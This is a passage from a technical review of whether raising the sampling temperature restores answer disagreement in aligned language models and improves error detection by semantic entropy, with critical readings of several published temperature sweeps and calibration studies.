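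A higher token temperature can also make the replies as a whole less varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which the first token is nearly a coin toss. After one outcome the second token is also nearly a coin toss, and after the other it is almost certain. Raising the temperature evens out the odds for the first token, so the sampler follows the more variable branch less often. In their example, the entropy of the pair is 1.08 at T = 0.1, 1.05 at T = 0.5 and 1.07 at T = 1. The dip is tiny and occurs below the temperatures that the remedy uses, and they leave open whether it is relevant to real language models. The example still shows that a higher temperature doesn't guarantee more disagreement between replies, useful or not.

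Slocum and colleagues avoid the token problem by changing the training. They split the penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that keeps replies probable under the starting model, so developers can set the variety separately. The ideal result is the DPO model with a higher temperature applied to whole replies. On TruthfulQA and the multiple-choice test MMLU, models trained this way were better calibrated than the starting model and had accuracy similar to the DPO version's. But increasing variety this way still flattens the starting model and the reward by the same power, so questions X and Y would remain indistinguishable. Weakening the reward alone requires a larger β in ordinary preference training. Developers have to choose β before training, whereas a user can change the temperature at any time.

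### A separate temperature for each token

One reply to these objections is that different tokens need different temperatures. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that only a small share of the tokens in a reply carry its facts, and that overconfidence after RLHF varies with the type of token. A single temperature fitted to all tokens mostly reflects the ones that carry no facts, so the model often remains overconfident on the factual ones.

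Their method adds a small network that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal state. They train it on ordinary instruction data, with a loss that rewards confidence when the model's top choice is the correct next token and pushes the distribution towards uniform when it is wrong. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, the method reduced calibration error on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.125, compared with 0.270 for a single fitted temperature. The error fell from 0.221 to 0.069 on TriviaQA and from 0.507 to 0.197 on TruthfulQA. Qwen-7b-Chat improved much less on TriviaQA, from 0.272 to 0.254.

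This answers part of the case against temperature. Questions X and Y had identical output probabilities, but the model's internal state may differ between them, and a network that reads this state could assign them different temperatures. But the useful information would then come from the network, which has learned where the model tends to be wrong. The network is closer to a trained error detector than to a reversal of alignment training, and a user who can only set the temperature has no access to it.

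Like ordinary temperature, the method never changes the ranking of the possible next tokens. In the example with six phrasings, it could bring A and B close to a tie on the first token but could not put B ahead.

The method's effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is also uncertain. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-13b-Chat's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.061, but its Brier score stayed at 0.200. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it reflects both calibration and this separation. Since calibration improved and the Brier score didn't, the separation probably got worse. For free-text answers, Xie and colleagues computed confidence by averaging the rescaled probabilities of the tokens in a reply the original model had already written. They did not sample new answers at the predicted temperatures, and they say that combining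 the method with semantic uncertainty is untested.

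## How much disagreement returns at higher temperature

The third premise is that disagreement in meaning returns at usable temperatures. Liu ran the most direct test, a temperature sweep on TruthfulQA that measured the share of questions on which an aligned model still gives the same answer every time. That share falls only modestly as temperature rises, and it depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

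### How much there is to restore

Liu compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Each version answered the first 200 questions ten times at T = 1. The single-cluster rate rose from 1.0% in the base version to 28.5% in the aligned one. The average number of clusters fell from 9.26 to 3.58, and mean semantic entropy fell from 2.16 to 0.83, out of a maximum of 2.30.

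Other aligned models had much lower rates on the same questions. The rate was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 4.0% for Zephyr (a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO), 1.0% for Mistral's own instruct model and 0.5%, or a single question, for Tulu-3 (built on Llama-3.1-8B). Zephyr and Tulu-3 have public checkpoints from each stage of training, and both base models had a rate of 0%. Zephyr's rate rose to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Tulu-3's was still 0% after fine-tuning. In its last stage, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning, Tulu-3's average number of clusters even rose slightly, from 9.02 to 9.31.

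By this measure, a higher temperature could restore almost no lost disagreement in several aligned models. Raising it matters mainly for models like Qwen3-14B. Its developers have not published a version with fine-tuning only, so outsiders can't tell which stage of training narrowed its range of answers.

### The temperature sweep

The sweep covers 50 questions, with five answers to each.

| Temperature | Single-cluster rate | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters (out of 5) |
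|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 31 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 23 | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21 | 2.16 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 19 | 2.42 |

The rate of single-cluster questions falls at every step, so some disagreement returns, but most of it returns below T = 1. Between 0.3 and 1.0, the number of single-cluster questions drops by ten. Someone sampling at 0.3 would therefore gain by moving to 1.0, but would only recover disagreement that the low temperature had hidden. The proposed remedy is to raise the temperature above 1.0, and between 1.0 and 1.5 the number drops by only two. With so few questions, the 95% interval around the final 38% runs from about 26% to 52%, so a change of two questions could easily be chance. If the base model's rate on these questions was also about 1%, going from T = 1 to T = 1.5 closed roughly a tenth of the gap to the base model.

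The arithmetic suggests a small effect. If the leading answer is 5 points ahead of its only rival, as in the earlier example, five draws include the rival 3% of the time at T = 1, 16% at T = 1.5 and 58% at T = 3. Liu didn't go above T = 1.5, which is too low to reveal many rivals that far behind. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether a higher temperature would have produced rival answers or nonsense on the remaining 19 questions.

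Liu also draws a stronger conclusion, that changing the decoding settings cannot undo the loss. The supporting experiment compared plain sampling from Qwen3-14B at T = 1 with three alternatives on 200 questions. The single-cluster rate was 28.5% at baseline, 33.5% with a nucleus of 0.9, and 30.0% both with a nucleus of 0.95 and at T = 0.7. All three alternatives narrow the distribution, so there was no reason to expect them to lower the rate. The experiment is good evidence that tighter sampling doesn't help, but it didn't test looser sampling. The sweep did, and it provides weak evidence against Liu's conclusion.

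### What counts as the same answer

Liu's main clustering method compares spelling instead of meaning. It breaks each answer into pairs of adjacent characters and groups two answers together if at least 40% of the pairs that occur in either answer occur in both. Anyone can reproduce the method, and it needs no second model. But it can put two answers with the same content in different clusters because they use different words, so some of the disagreement it finds is only a difference in wording.

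Liu compared this method with two others. One converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and merges answers whose embeddings point in similar directions. The other uses the entailment test of Kuhn and colleagues, with judge models of three sizes. The results differ so much that a single-cluster rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

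| Model | Questions | Token limit | Grouping method | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 790 | 40 | Character overlap | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 790 | 40 | Embeddings | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 40 | Character overlap | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 40 | Entailment | 6% to 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 40 | Character overlap | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 200 | Character overlap | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 200 | Embeddings | 33.5% |

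On 322 of the 790 questions, the overlap method found several clusters (3.3 on average) where the embeddings found one. Liu thinks the model varies its wording on these questions but not its meaning, and concludes that the overlap method understates the problem. The entailment results suggest that the meaning varies too. When Liu applied the entailment test to 30 questions on which the embeddings had found one cluster, only 19% of answer pairs entailed each other in both directions. On 20 questions with several clusters, the figure was 9%. The embeddings may be too lenient, but the entailment test may also be too strict, as Liu argues, for answers of a sentence or more. Two answers may both say that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and fail the test because each adds a different detail.

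Two embedding models also disagreed about which questions had one cluster. On 50 questions answered by Mistral-7B, one model put 78% of questions in a single cluster and the other 92%, but the correlation between their cluster counts was 0.03. Liu reads this as independent confirmation. Both rates are high, but if both models were detecting shared meaning, they should mostly have picked out the same questions. The correlation is uncertain because the sample is small and few questions had more than one cluster. Still, the result gives little reason to trust the embedding rate as a measure of agreement in meaning.

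How often answers appear to agree also depends heavily on the similarity threshold for merging them. Raising the threshold merges fewer answers, so the single-cluster rate should fall. In Liu's appendix, it falls from 59% to 29% for character overlap and from 95.5% to 18% for embeddings over the ranges tested. Liu writes in the main text that both rates rise with the threshold, which looks like a mistake.

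Answer length has a similar effect. A limit of 40 tokens kept the average answer to 27 words, so it must have cut many answers short. When Liu raised the limit to 100 tokens, Qwen3-14B's rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 10%, and at 200 tokens it was 8%. Its average number of clusters rose from 3.0 to 8.3, not far below the base model's 9.26 in the comparison on 200 questions. Longer answers can differ more in wording, so the overlap method splits them more often even if they agree. Liu accepts that this explains part of the fall, but argues that the rate levels off after 100 tokens because the remaining agreement is real. However, the rates at 100 and 200 tokens represent only five and four questions.

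In the abstract, Liu reports a much higher rate for 200 tokens, 33.5% of 200 questions, and presents it as a larger repeat of the 50-question test. This doesn't conflict with the 8%, which is Qwen3-14B's rate by character overlap, because the 33.5% is Mistral-7B's rate by embeddings. By character overlap, Mistral-7B's rate on the same 200 questions was only 1.0%. Liu also contrasts the 33.5% with 0% for the base model, but all of Liu's comparisons between base and aligned models use character overlap. The rate at which a base model's answers would form a single cluster by embeddings is therefore unknown and may be well above zero.

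The temperature sweep's rate at T = 1 is 42%, almost identical to the 41.9% that the overlap method gives for five answers on the full set of questions, so the sweep very probably used that method. Rewording could therefore account for part of the fall from 42% to 38%, and part of the larger fall at lower temperatures. Clustering the same answers by meaning at each temperature would show how much of the fall is due to rewording.

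### What the token probabilities still show

When all ten answers to a question agree, the model may still have spread probability over several possible next tokens while generating them. Liu measured this spread with token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the tokens of a single answer. On these single-cluster questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, against 0.500 for semantic entropy. On the remaining questions the two were close, at 0.587 and 0.572 respectively.

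The aligned model's probabilities still differ a little between right and wrong answers that look equally certain in ten samples, so a higher temperature could reveal some of that difference. Liu found that Zephyr's training reduced average token entropy from 1.175 to 0.776, or 66% of the base model's value. But an AUROC of 0.603 is a weak signal. The correctness labels came from a small Llama model that matched TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time, and labelling errors usually pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so the true value may be somewhat higher.

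Token entropy did better on GSM8K maths problems, with an AUROC of up to 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849, and adding entropy improved this by only 0.002. Ordinary sampling isn't always worse, either. When Mistral-7B had up to 200 tokens for each TruthfulQA answer, semantic entropy at T = 1 had an AUROC of 0.639 with entailment clustering and 0.625 with character overlap. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.603 result because the model and answer length differ, but they show that disagreement can carry some information in an aligned model without raising the temperature.

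Anyone who can read the token probabilities can compute token entropy from one answer, which takes much less computation than sampling ten more at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature therefore makes most sense for users of services that return only text.

A moderate temperature would be enough if the goal were total token entropy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On AMC23, a set of competition maths problems, the trained model's output entropy was 0.22 at T = 0.6. At T = 0.9 it rose to 0.47, about the same as the base model's at T = 0.6. The trained model's performance stayed fairly stable across temperatures, whereas the base model's dropped above T = 1.

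This matching was meant to make it fair to compare the two models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. Pass@k is a useful check because it depends on which answers the model produces, while entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread. In the earlier example of two answers, one with six phrasings, a temperature of 2 restored nearly all the semantic entropy, but the wrong answer was still more likely. Two models with equal token entropy can differ even more than that, because one may spread its probability over different answers and the other over synonyms.

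### Where the added randomness goes

Raising the temperature flattens every token's distribution, whether or not the token matters to the answer. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, give the example "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". Changing "proposed" to "introduced" keeps the meaning, but changing "Einstein" to "Schweitzer" does not. Most of the randomness that a higher temperature adds may go into word choices that don't affect the meaning.

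Their alternative takes a first answer and uses an entailment model to find the token substitutions that would do most to make a new answer contradict it. It favours substitutes that are already likely under the language model, inserts the best one and has the language model generate the rest. This produces conflicting answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so the method reweights them by their original probabilities. Unlike raising the temperature, it therefore estimates the disagreement in the model's existing distribution.

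On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, ten answers produced this way contained 74% more semantic clusters than ten ordinary samples. Aichberger and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.25 to 2 for the ordinary samples and concluded that raising the temperature does not produce enough variety in meaning. The comparison is a little weaker than this suggests, because they used the temperature that performed best at uncertainty estimation, which may not be the one that gave the most clusters. A higher temperature might have narrowed the gap. They also tested only OPT models, which are base models, so the experiment doesn't show what raising the temperature does after alignment.

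The extra clusters of distinct meanings made little difference to error detection on the same dataset. Across four model sizes, the targeted method's AUROC was within 0.005 of the AUROC for ordinary sampling with the same entropy formula. On TruthfulQA, however, the targeted method's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.10 higher.

Another part of the randomness produces incoherent text. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models on tasks with many acceptable replies. They distinguish validity, the probability that a reply is acceptable, from diversity, how evenly the model covers the acceptable replies. On a factual question, plausible rival answers would take the place of the acceptable replies, and raising the temperature would help only if the rival answers appeared before nonsense did.

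Their argument that this is difficult rests on the shape of the distributions. Near the top of the ranking, each token tends to be less probable than the one above it by a roughly constant factor, and a long tail follows. To see how raising the temperature affects such a distribution, suppose a reply has ten points at which exactly two next tokens are acceptable, so there are 1,024 acceptable replies. At each point, the two acceptable tokens rank first and second, and every token is a tenth as probable as the one above it. The last column below gives the number of equally likely replies that would have the same entropy as the acceptable ones.

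| Temperature | Acceptable replies | Effective number of different acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 248 |
| 3 | 9% | 516 |

At T = 2 the acceptable replies are far more varied, but almost two in three replies contain an unacceptable token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this tradeoff. If a reply has m such choice points and the share of invalid replies must stay below ε, diversity can be at most e^(−m·c(ε)), where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. In that limit, each additional choice at least halves the fraction of acceptable replies that the model effectively covers. They treat the constant factor as a convenient approximation, and real distributions can do better or worse.

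Truncation can remove the tail of invalid tokens, and in a favourable case it solves the problem completely. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, keeping exactly as many tokens as there were valid continuations gave perfect validity and perfect diversity. The valid tokens all ranked above the invalid ones, so the temperature could rise without producing invalid answers. But users don't know the right number of tokens in advance, and top-k, top-p and min-p all did worse.

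On open-ended prompts, valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched a grid of temperatures and truncation settings for the most varied output in which at least 80% of replies were valid. Temperature without truncation reached an embedding diversity of 0.25. Top-p also reached 0.25, min-p 0.29 and top-k 0.33. A filter given the valid choices for the first two tokens, and applied only to those tokens, reached 0.40. Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, but the averages suggest that the models had coherent alternatives that no setting of the ordinary controls would bring out.

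### Temperature compared with prompting

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of high temperature on open-ended prompts. The researchers collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and compared the replies by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 means that two embeddings point the same way). At T = 1 with top-p set to 0.9, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and prompt. At T = 2 with min-p set to 0.1, 61.2% were still above 0.8 and 81% above 0.7. The paper describes these last two figures as shares of individual pairs of replies, not of averages, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

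The second setting was also less extreme than its temperature of 2 suggests, because min-p at 0.1 and T = 2 removes every token that was less than a hundredth as probable as the top token at T = 1. The test therefore shows that considerable similarity remains when the temperature is doubled and unlikely tokens are removed, but it does not show what happens at higher temperatures without truncation.

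For reference, Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between unrelated replies to different prompts, though they note that this only shows the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 54% to 61% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement at T = 2 could therefore come from replies that share a topic and a style but not an idea. This doesn't explain all of it, because 61.2% of pairs at T = 2 were above 0.8, two to three times the share among replies with different ideas.

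Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that min-p increases diversity, citing a reanalysis of its inventors' human ratings. If they are right, min-p's failure here doesn't show that other changes to sampling or prompting would fail too. In a test of five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 15 models at T = 1, the most effective one cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective number of dimensions that one model's replies occupied in embedding space from 17.4 to 28.9, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Prompting, like temperature, can increase the variety measured by embeddings without adding many new ideas.

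Zhang and colleagues also used poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash to compare ordinary prompts, at different temperatures, with their method of asking a model for several replies and their probabilities. Liu cites their method as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity by prompting alone. But poems and metaphors have no right answer, so this variety doesn't indicate error.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared the effects of temperature and prompting in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They asked models with 7 billion parameters which colour they associated with each of 199 words, and treated repeated runs as 150 simulated people who each answered twice. Some runs used a higher temperature, up to 2. Others kept the default temperature but preceded the question with a description of a person, an unrelated sentence or an unrelated sentence with its words scrambled. Their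 score reflects how much the variation between people differs from the variation within one person, and real people score 15.82. In a regression, prompting had an effect of 0.294 on this score and temperature an effect of 0.093. Alignment generally left the score unchanged or lowered it, but the aligned Gemma model scored higher than its counterpart in the temperature tests.

The design of the comparison favours prompting. Different prompts give each simulated person a different distribution of answers, whereas raising only the temperature leaves all 150 with the same one. Answers from two simulated people should then differ, on average, as much as repeated answers from one person, so a higher temperature can raise the score only by adding noise. Someone who samples one question ten times wants to know the total spread of the answers, which this score doesn't measure.

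In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used these judgments to estimate the probability that the simulated people held more than one underlying concept. Raising the temperature lowered this probability very slightly, with an effect of −0.018, against 0.019 for prompting. At high temperatures, some models gave so many invalid replies that Murthy and colleagues had to drop those settings. The simulated people agreed with one another no more often than real people do, and sometimes less, but their differing answers rarely fell into the consistent groups that would indicate different concepts.

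## Whether the recovered disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones

The fourth premise is that raising the temperature adds more disagreement on questions a model gets wrong than on those it gets right. If so, AUROC should rise with temperature. Several groups have measured AUROC at different temperatures, and the temperatures they favour range from 0.3 to about 2.4. Two separate effects can explain much of this spread. Raising the temperature makes small differences in confidence visible in a handful of samples, and it can change which questions look uncertain.

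### What ten samples can reveal

Take a question with two possible answers, and let d be the leading answer's lead in score. At temperature T, the rival's share is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(d/T))

As with two lettered options, changing the temperature T never alters which of two questions looks more certain. Raising it therefore adds no information to exact probabilities and leaves their AUROC unchanged.

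Ten samples give only a rough estimate of those probabilities, and here temperature does matter. Suppose the model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.999 on a question it gets right and 0.95 on a question it gets wrong. The table shows the expected number of rival answers in ten draws and the AUROC of semantic entropy over many such pairs of questions.

| Temperature | Rival answers, right question | Rival answers, wrong question | AUROC with ten samples |
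|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.62 |

With exact probabilities, the AUROC would be 1 in every row. At T = 1, about 59% of the pairs tie because neither question shows a rival answer. At T = 2, only 17% tie, and the question answered wrongly usually shows more disagreement. At higher temperatures, both questions move towards an even split, and more of the comparisons come down to chance. The best temperature in this example is a little above 2.

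Drawing more samples has the same benefit. In this simple case, it takes about 28 samples at T = 1 to reach the AUROC that ten samples give at T = 2. But if the model is more confident on the question it gets wrong, raising the temperature makes the AUROC worse. It is then 0.30 at T = 1, instead of 0.70, and falls to 0.13 at T = 2.

In the formula, the rival's share depends only on d/T, so if alignment training doubles every lead, the aligned model at T = 2 behaves exactly like the base model at T = 1. Each AUROC in the column stays the same but occurs at twice the temperature. If the base model did best at T = 0.5, the aligned model would do best at T = 1. Under this assumption, raising the temperature could restore the base model's best AUROC but never exceed it.

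### When heating changes the ranking

When questions have more than two possible answers, raising the temperature can change which question looks more uncertain, even if the answer probabilities are known exactly. Suppose that at T = 1, the top answer to question P has a probability of 90% and the only other answer has 10%, while the top answer to question Q has 95% and five other answers have 1% each. The model is less confident on P. At T = 2, the top answer has 75% on P but only 66% on Q, so the model now looks less confident on Q. Ranking the two questions by semantic entropy gives the same reversal.

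Whether this helps depends on which question the model got wrong. Raising the temperature has replaced a correct ranking with an incorrect one if the model confused two plausible candidates on P and knew the answer to Q, but it has corrected the ranking if the model got P right and Q wrong. In general, a higher temperature makes disagreement depend more on how many alternatives there are and less on how probable each one is. Every question has the same tens of thousands of tokens available as alternatives, so at very high temperatures the amount of disagreement depends almost not at all on the question.

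Answer length can also affect disagreement. If raising the temperature gives each token a 2% chance of changing the answer, a two-token answer changes about 4% of the time and a ten-token answer about 18% of the time. Questions with long answers then look more uncertain, whether or not the model knows the answer.

In theory, therefore, raising the temperature could make disagreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones, worse at it, or better at first and then worse. Finding out which happens in a real model requires grading its answers.

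### Sweeps up to T = 1

Kuhn and colleagues ran an early temperature sweep on TriviaQA, using the OPT base models. Semantic entropy and a length-corrected entropy computed without regard to meaning were both best at detecting errors at T = 0.5. They explain this as a tradeoff in which a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, covering more of the possible meanings, but also makes fewer of them correct. They measured variety by the overlap in wording between samples, so they can't tell how much of the added variety was in meaning.

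No aligned models were tested, but the result is still relevant to raising their sampling temperature, which is usually meant to restore the disagreement the base model showed at T = 1. For the base models tested, error detection worked best below T = 1, so restoring that disagreement exactly would not have been ideal.

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) compared fixed temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0 on a wider range of tasks. They tested the base model Falcon-40B and three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Falcon, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and BioASQ (biology). For each question, they drew five answers to measure uncertainty, and a second language model graded a separate answer drawn at T = 0.1.

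The best temperature varied by model and dataset. Semantic entropy worked best for the base model Falcon-40B at 0.6 on TriviaQA and at 0.3 on SVAMP. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it worked best at 1.0, the highest temperature tested, so the optimum may be higher. On TriviaQA, then, the instruct model peaked at a higher temperature than the base model, as the formula predicts if alignment enlarges the leads. This is weak evidence, however, because the two models also differ in size.

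The choice of temperature made a considerable difference. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.824 at the best temperature and an average of 0.728 at a temperature picked at random from the range. On Natural Questions, the same model's figures were 0.737 and 0.694.

These sweeps show that a very low temperature can hide useful disagreement in aligned models. They don't test the remedy, which is raising the temperature above T = 1.

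### Function calls at T = 1.5

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested temperatures above 1 in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. In function calling, a model writes a short command that another program executes, such as a bank transfer or a database search. A wrong call can do permanent damage, so it is valuable to have a warning before the program runs it. They tested eight instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They graded the answer each model gives when it always picks the top token, and drew ten more answers to measure disagreement.

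The models were much more confident on this task than on Natural Questions. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71, and the ten samples fell into an average of 3.4 clusters, compared with 6.4. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct added the year 1882 to a call that should not have included a year. Every sample meant the same as the graded answer, so disagreement between samples did not flag the error, although the token probabilities showed slight uncertainty at the word "year".

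On four tasks combined, semantic entropy at T = 1 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. This score was computed by clustering calls by their parsed structure, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. The probability of the single graded answer, computed by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, had an AUROC of 0.76 on the same tasks. Counting only the tokens that decide what the call does raised that to 0.78.

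Raising the temperature to 1.5 brought semantic entropy level with the plain probability score or slightly above it, and roughly level with the 0.78 variant. The gain was therefore about 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the task. Drawing 30 samples instead of ten at T = 1 also matched the plain score, but not the variant. This roughly agrees with the two-answer example, where a moderate increase in temperature had the same effect as drawing two to three times as many samples.

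This is good evidence for the fourth premise in one setting. All eight models are aligned, the graded answer stays the same at every temperature, and parsing removes most of the format differences that could be mistaken for disagreement. The gain is modest, though, because ten samples drawn at a higher temperature only matched a score computed from one answer.

Raising the temperature did not help enough on requests that no available function could satisfy, where any call is a mistake. With these requests added to the simplest task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 at T = 1, compared with 0.81 for the plain probability score, and it was still clearly behind at T = 1.5.

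### A temperature fitted to each task

Lamb and colleagues make the strongest case for adjusting temperature. They studied three instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, in which the model reads a passage that contains the answer. They fitted one temperature for each model and dataset instead of testing a grid. The fitting used about 60,000 training questions with known answers and adjusted the temperature to improve the model's predictions of individual tokens in those answers. They then used 2,000 more questions to choose among fitting settings by Brier score, and tested the result on another 2,000.

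They compared the fitted temperature with two fixed ones, 1.0 and 0.5, drawing ten answers per question at each temperature. The results below are for Qwen. The AUROCs are for discrete semantic entropy, and the calibration errors are for the share of answers in the largest cluster.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| AUROC, labelled T = 1 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
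| AUROC, labelled T = 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| AUROC, fitted | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| Calibration error, labelled T = 1 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.051 |
| Calibration error, labelled T = 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.319 | 0.050 |
| Calibration error, fitted | 0.080 | 0.155 | 0.058 |

All the fitted temperatures in the study are 1.00 or higher, so fitting either raises the temperature or leaves it at 1.00. This is consistent in direction with earlier work. Kadavath and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.5 for their RLHF models, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models need no such correction on short answers.

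But the table shows a strange pattern on TriviaQA, where the AUROC falls from 0.834 at T = 0.5 to 0.766 at T = 1, then rises to 0.853 at T = 1.80. Lamb and colleagues do not explain why both the lower and the higher temperature give better results than T = 1.

The calibration errors make the pattern hard to accept as it stands. On Natural Questions, Qwen gets about 33% of its answers right when it searches for the most probable answer. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy at T = 1 is 0.487, which must come almost entirely from overconfidence, since confidence can't fall 0.487 below an accuracy of 0.33. Lowering the temperature makes a model more confident, so the gap should be larger at T = 0.5, but in the table it is smaller, at 0.319.

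The results would be consistent if the labels of the two fixed settings were swapped somewhere between the code and the table. Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA would then rise steadily with temperature, from 0.766 at T = 0.5 to 0.834 at T = 1 and 0.853 at T = 1.80, while its calibration error would steadily fall. The results for Platt scaling also suggest a swap. Lamb and colleagues used this method, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, and trained it in very small steps. Its AUROCs of 0.839, 0.746 and 0.665 are almost identical to those labelled T = 0.5, but if the correction changed very little, the model would stay near T = 1. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only a rerun could confirm it.

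Whether or not the labels were swapped, error detection for Qwen is better at the fitted temperature than at T = 1, but the size of the gain differs. With the labels as printed, raising the temperature from 1 to the fitted value adds 0.087 to the AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.076 on Natural Questions and 0.211 on SQuAD. With the labels swapped, the gains are 0.019, 0.020 and 0.114. The cautious comparison is between the fitted temperature and the better of the two fixed settings, which gives the smaller gains.

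On that comparison, the other two models gained less consistently. When the score was the share of answers in the largest cluster, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.852 on TriviaQA, from 0.737 to 0.746 on Natural Questions and from 0.737 to 0.804 on SQuAD. Ministral's rose only from 0.842 to 0.843 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.748 to 0.728 on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, where Ministral's fitted temperature was only 1.09, its AUROC rose slightly for some scores and fell slightly for others.

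The published margins of error, mostly below 0.01, reflect variation across four repetitions on the same test questions, but not variation from the choice of questions. This matters most on SQuAD, where Qwen gets about 94% right and the AUROC depends on roughly 110 wrong answers. A gain of 0.114 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but a gain of 0.01 could be.

Lamb and colleagues also ran the experiment that Xie and colleagues had left open, sampling new answers with a separate temperature for each token. On Qwen this gave AUROCs of 0.843, 0.759 and 0.579 on the three datasets, all lower than with a single fitted temperature, and much lower on SQuAD. They suspect that the extra network learned to fit punctuation and other filler, because its training loss fell to near zero without it detecting errors any better. The better results from a single temperature count in favour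 of the remedy's basic idea.

### Which answer gets graded

An AUROC depends on which answers count as wrong, and temperature can change that too. In the results above, Lamb and colleagues took up to four answers from the largest cluster and marked the question correct if any of them matched the reference. Raising the temperature can change the largest cluster, and therefore which answers are graded.

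A hypothetical example shows how this can raise the AUROC without improving the detection of any existing error. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and its uncertainty score is useless, so the AUROC is 0.5. Raising the temperature then splits the votes on ten of the correct questions so evenly that a wrong answer wins. These ten new errors have the highest uncertainty scores, so they rank above every remaining right answer, but the score still doesn't separate the ten old errors from right answers. The AUROC rises to 0.75 even though accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

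Lamb and colleagues also report results from grading a fixed answer, the one the model gives when it always picks the top token. Under this grading, Qwen's gain over the better fixed setting stayed at 0.016 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.020 to 0.009 on Natural Questions and from 0.114 to 0.054 on SQuAD. About half of the SQuAD gain, the largest in the study, therefore depended on how the researchers chose the answer to grade.

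Lamb and colleagues prefer to grade the answer from the largest cluster because the answer and the uncertainty then come from the same distribution. This is the right test for a system that returns the majority answer. But most people would draw high-temperature samples only to check whether to trust an ordinary low-temperature answer. Grading that fixed answer is the fairer measure for this purpose, and Kuhn's, Cecere's and Ye's groups all used something close to it.

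Imperfect clustering is a smaller worry here than in many other studies. Before grouping the answers, Lamb and colleagues converted number words to digits and put dates into one format, which removes the false disagreement that can arise between a year and a full date. They checked 100 questions from Natural Questions and judged 94% of the clustering correct. Most of the mistakes separated replies that expressed ignorance in different words. This could make the method look better than it is, because those replies tend to be wrong and splitting them raises the entropy on those questions.

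### Better calibration without better detection

Ministral on Natural Questions is an example of the even effect described at the start, in which confidence drops everywhere and the ranking doesn't improve. At the fitted temperature of 1.70, its calibration error was 0.055, compared with 0.087 at the better fixed setting, but its AUROC was 0.020 lower.

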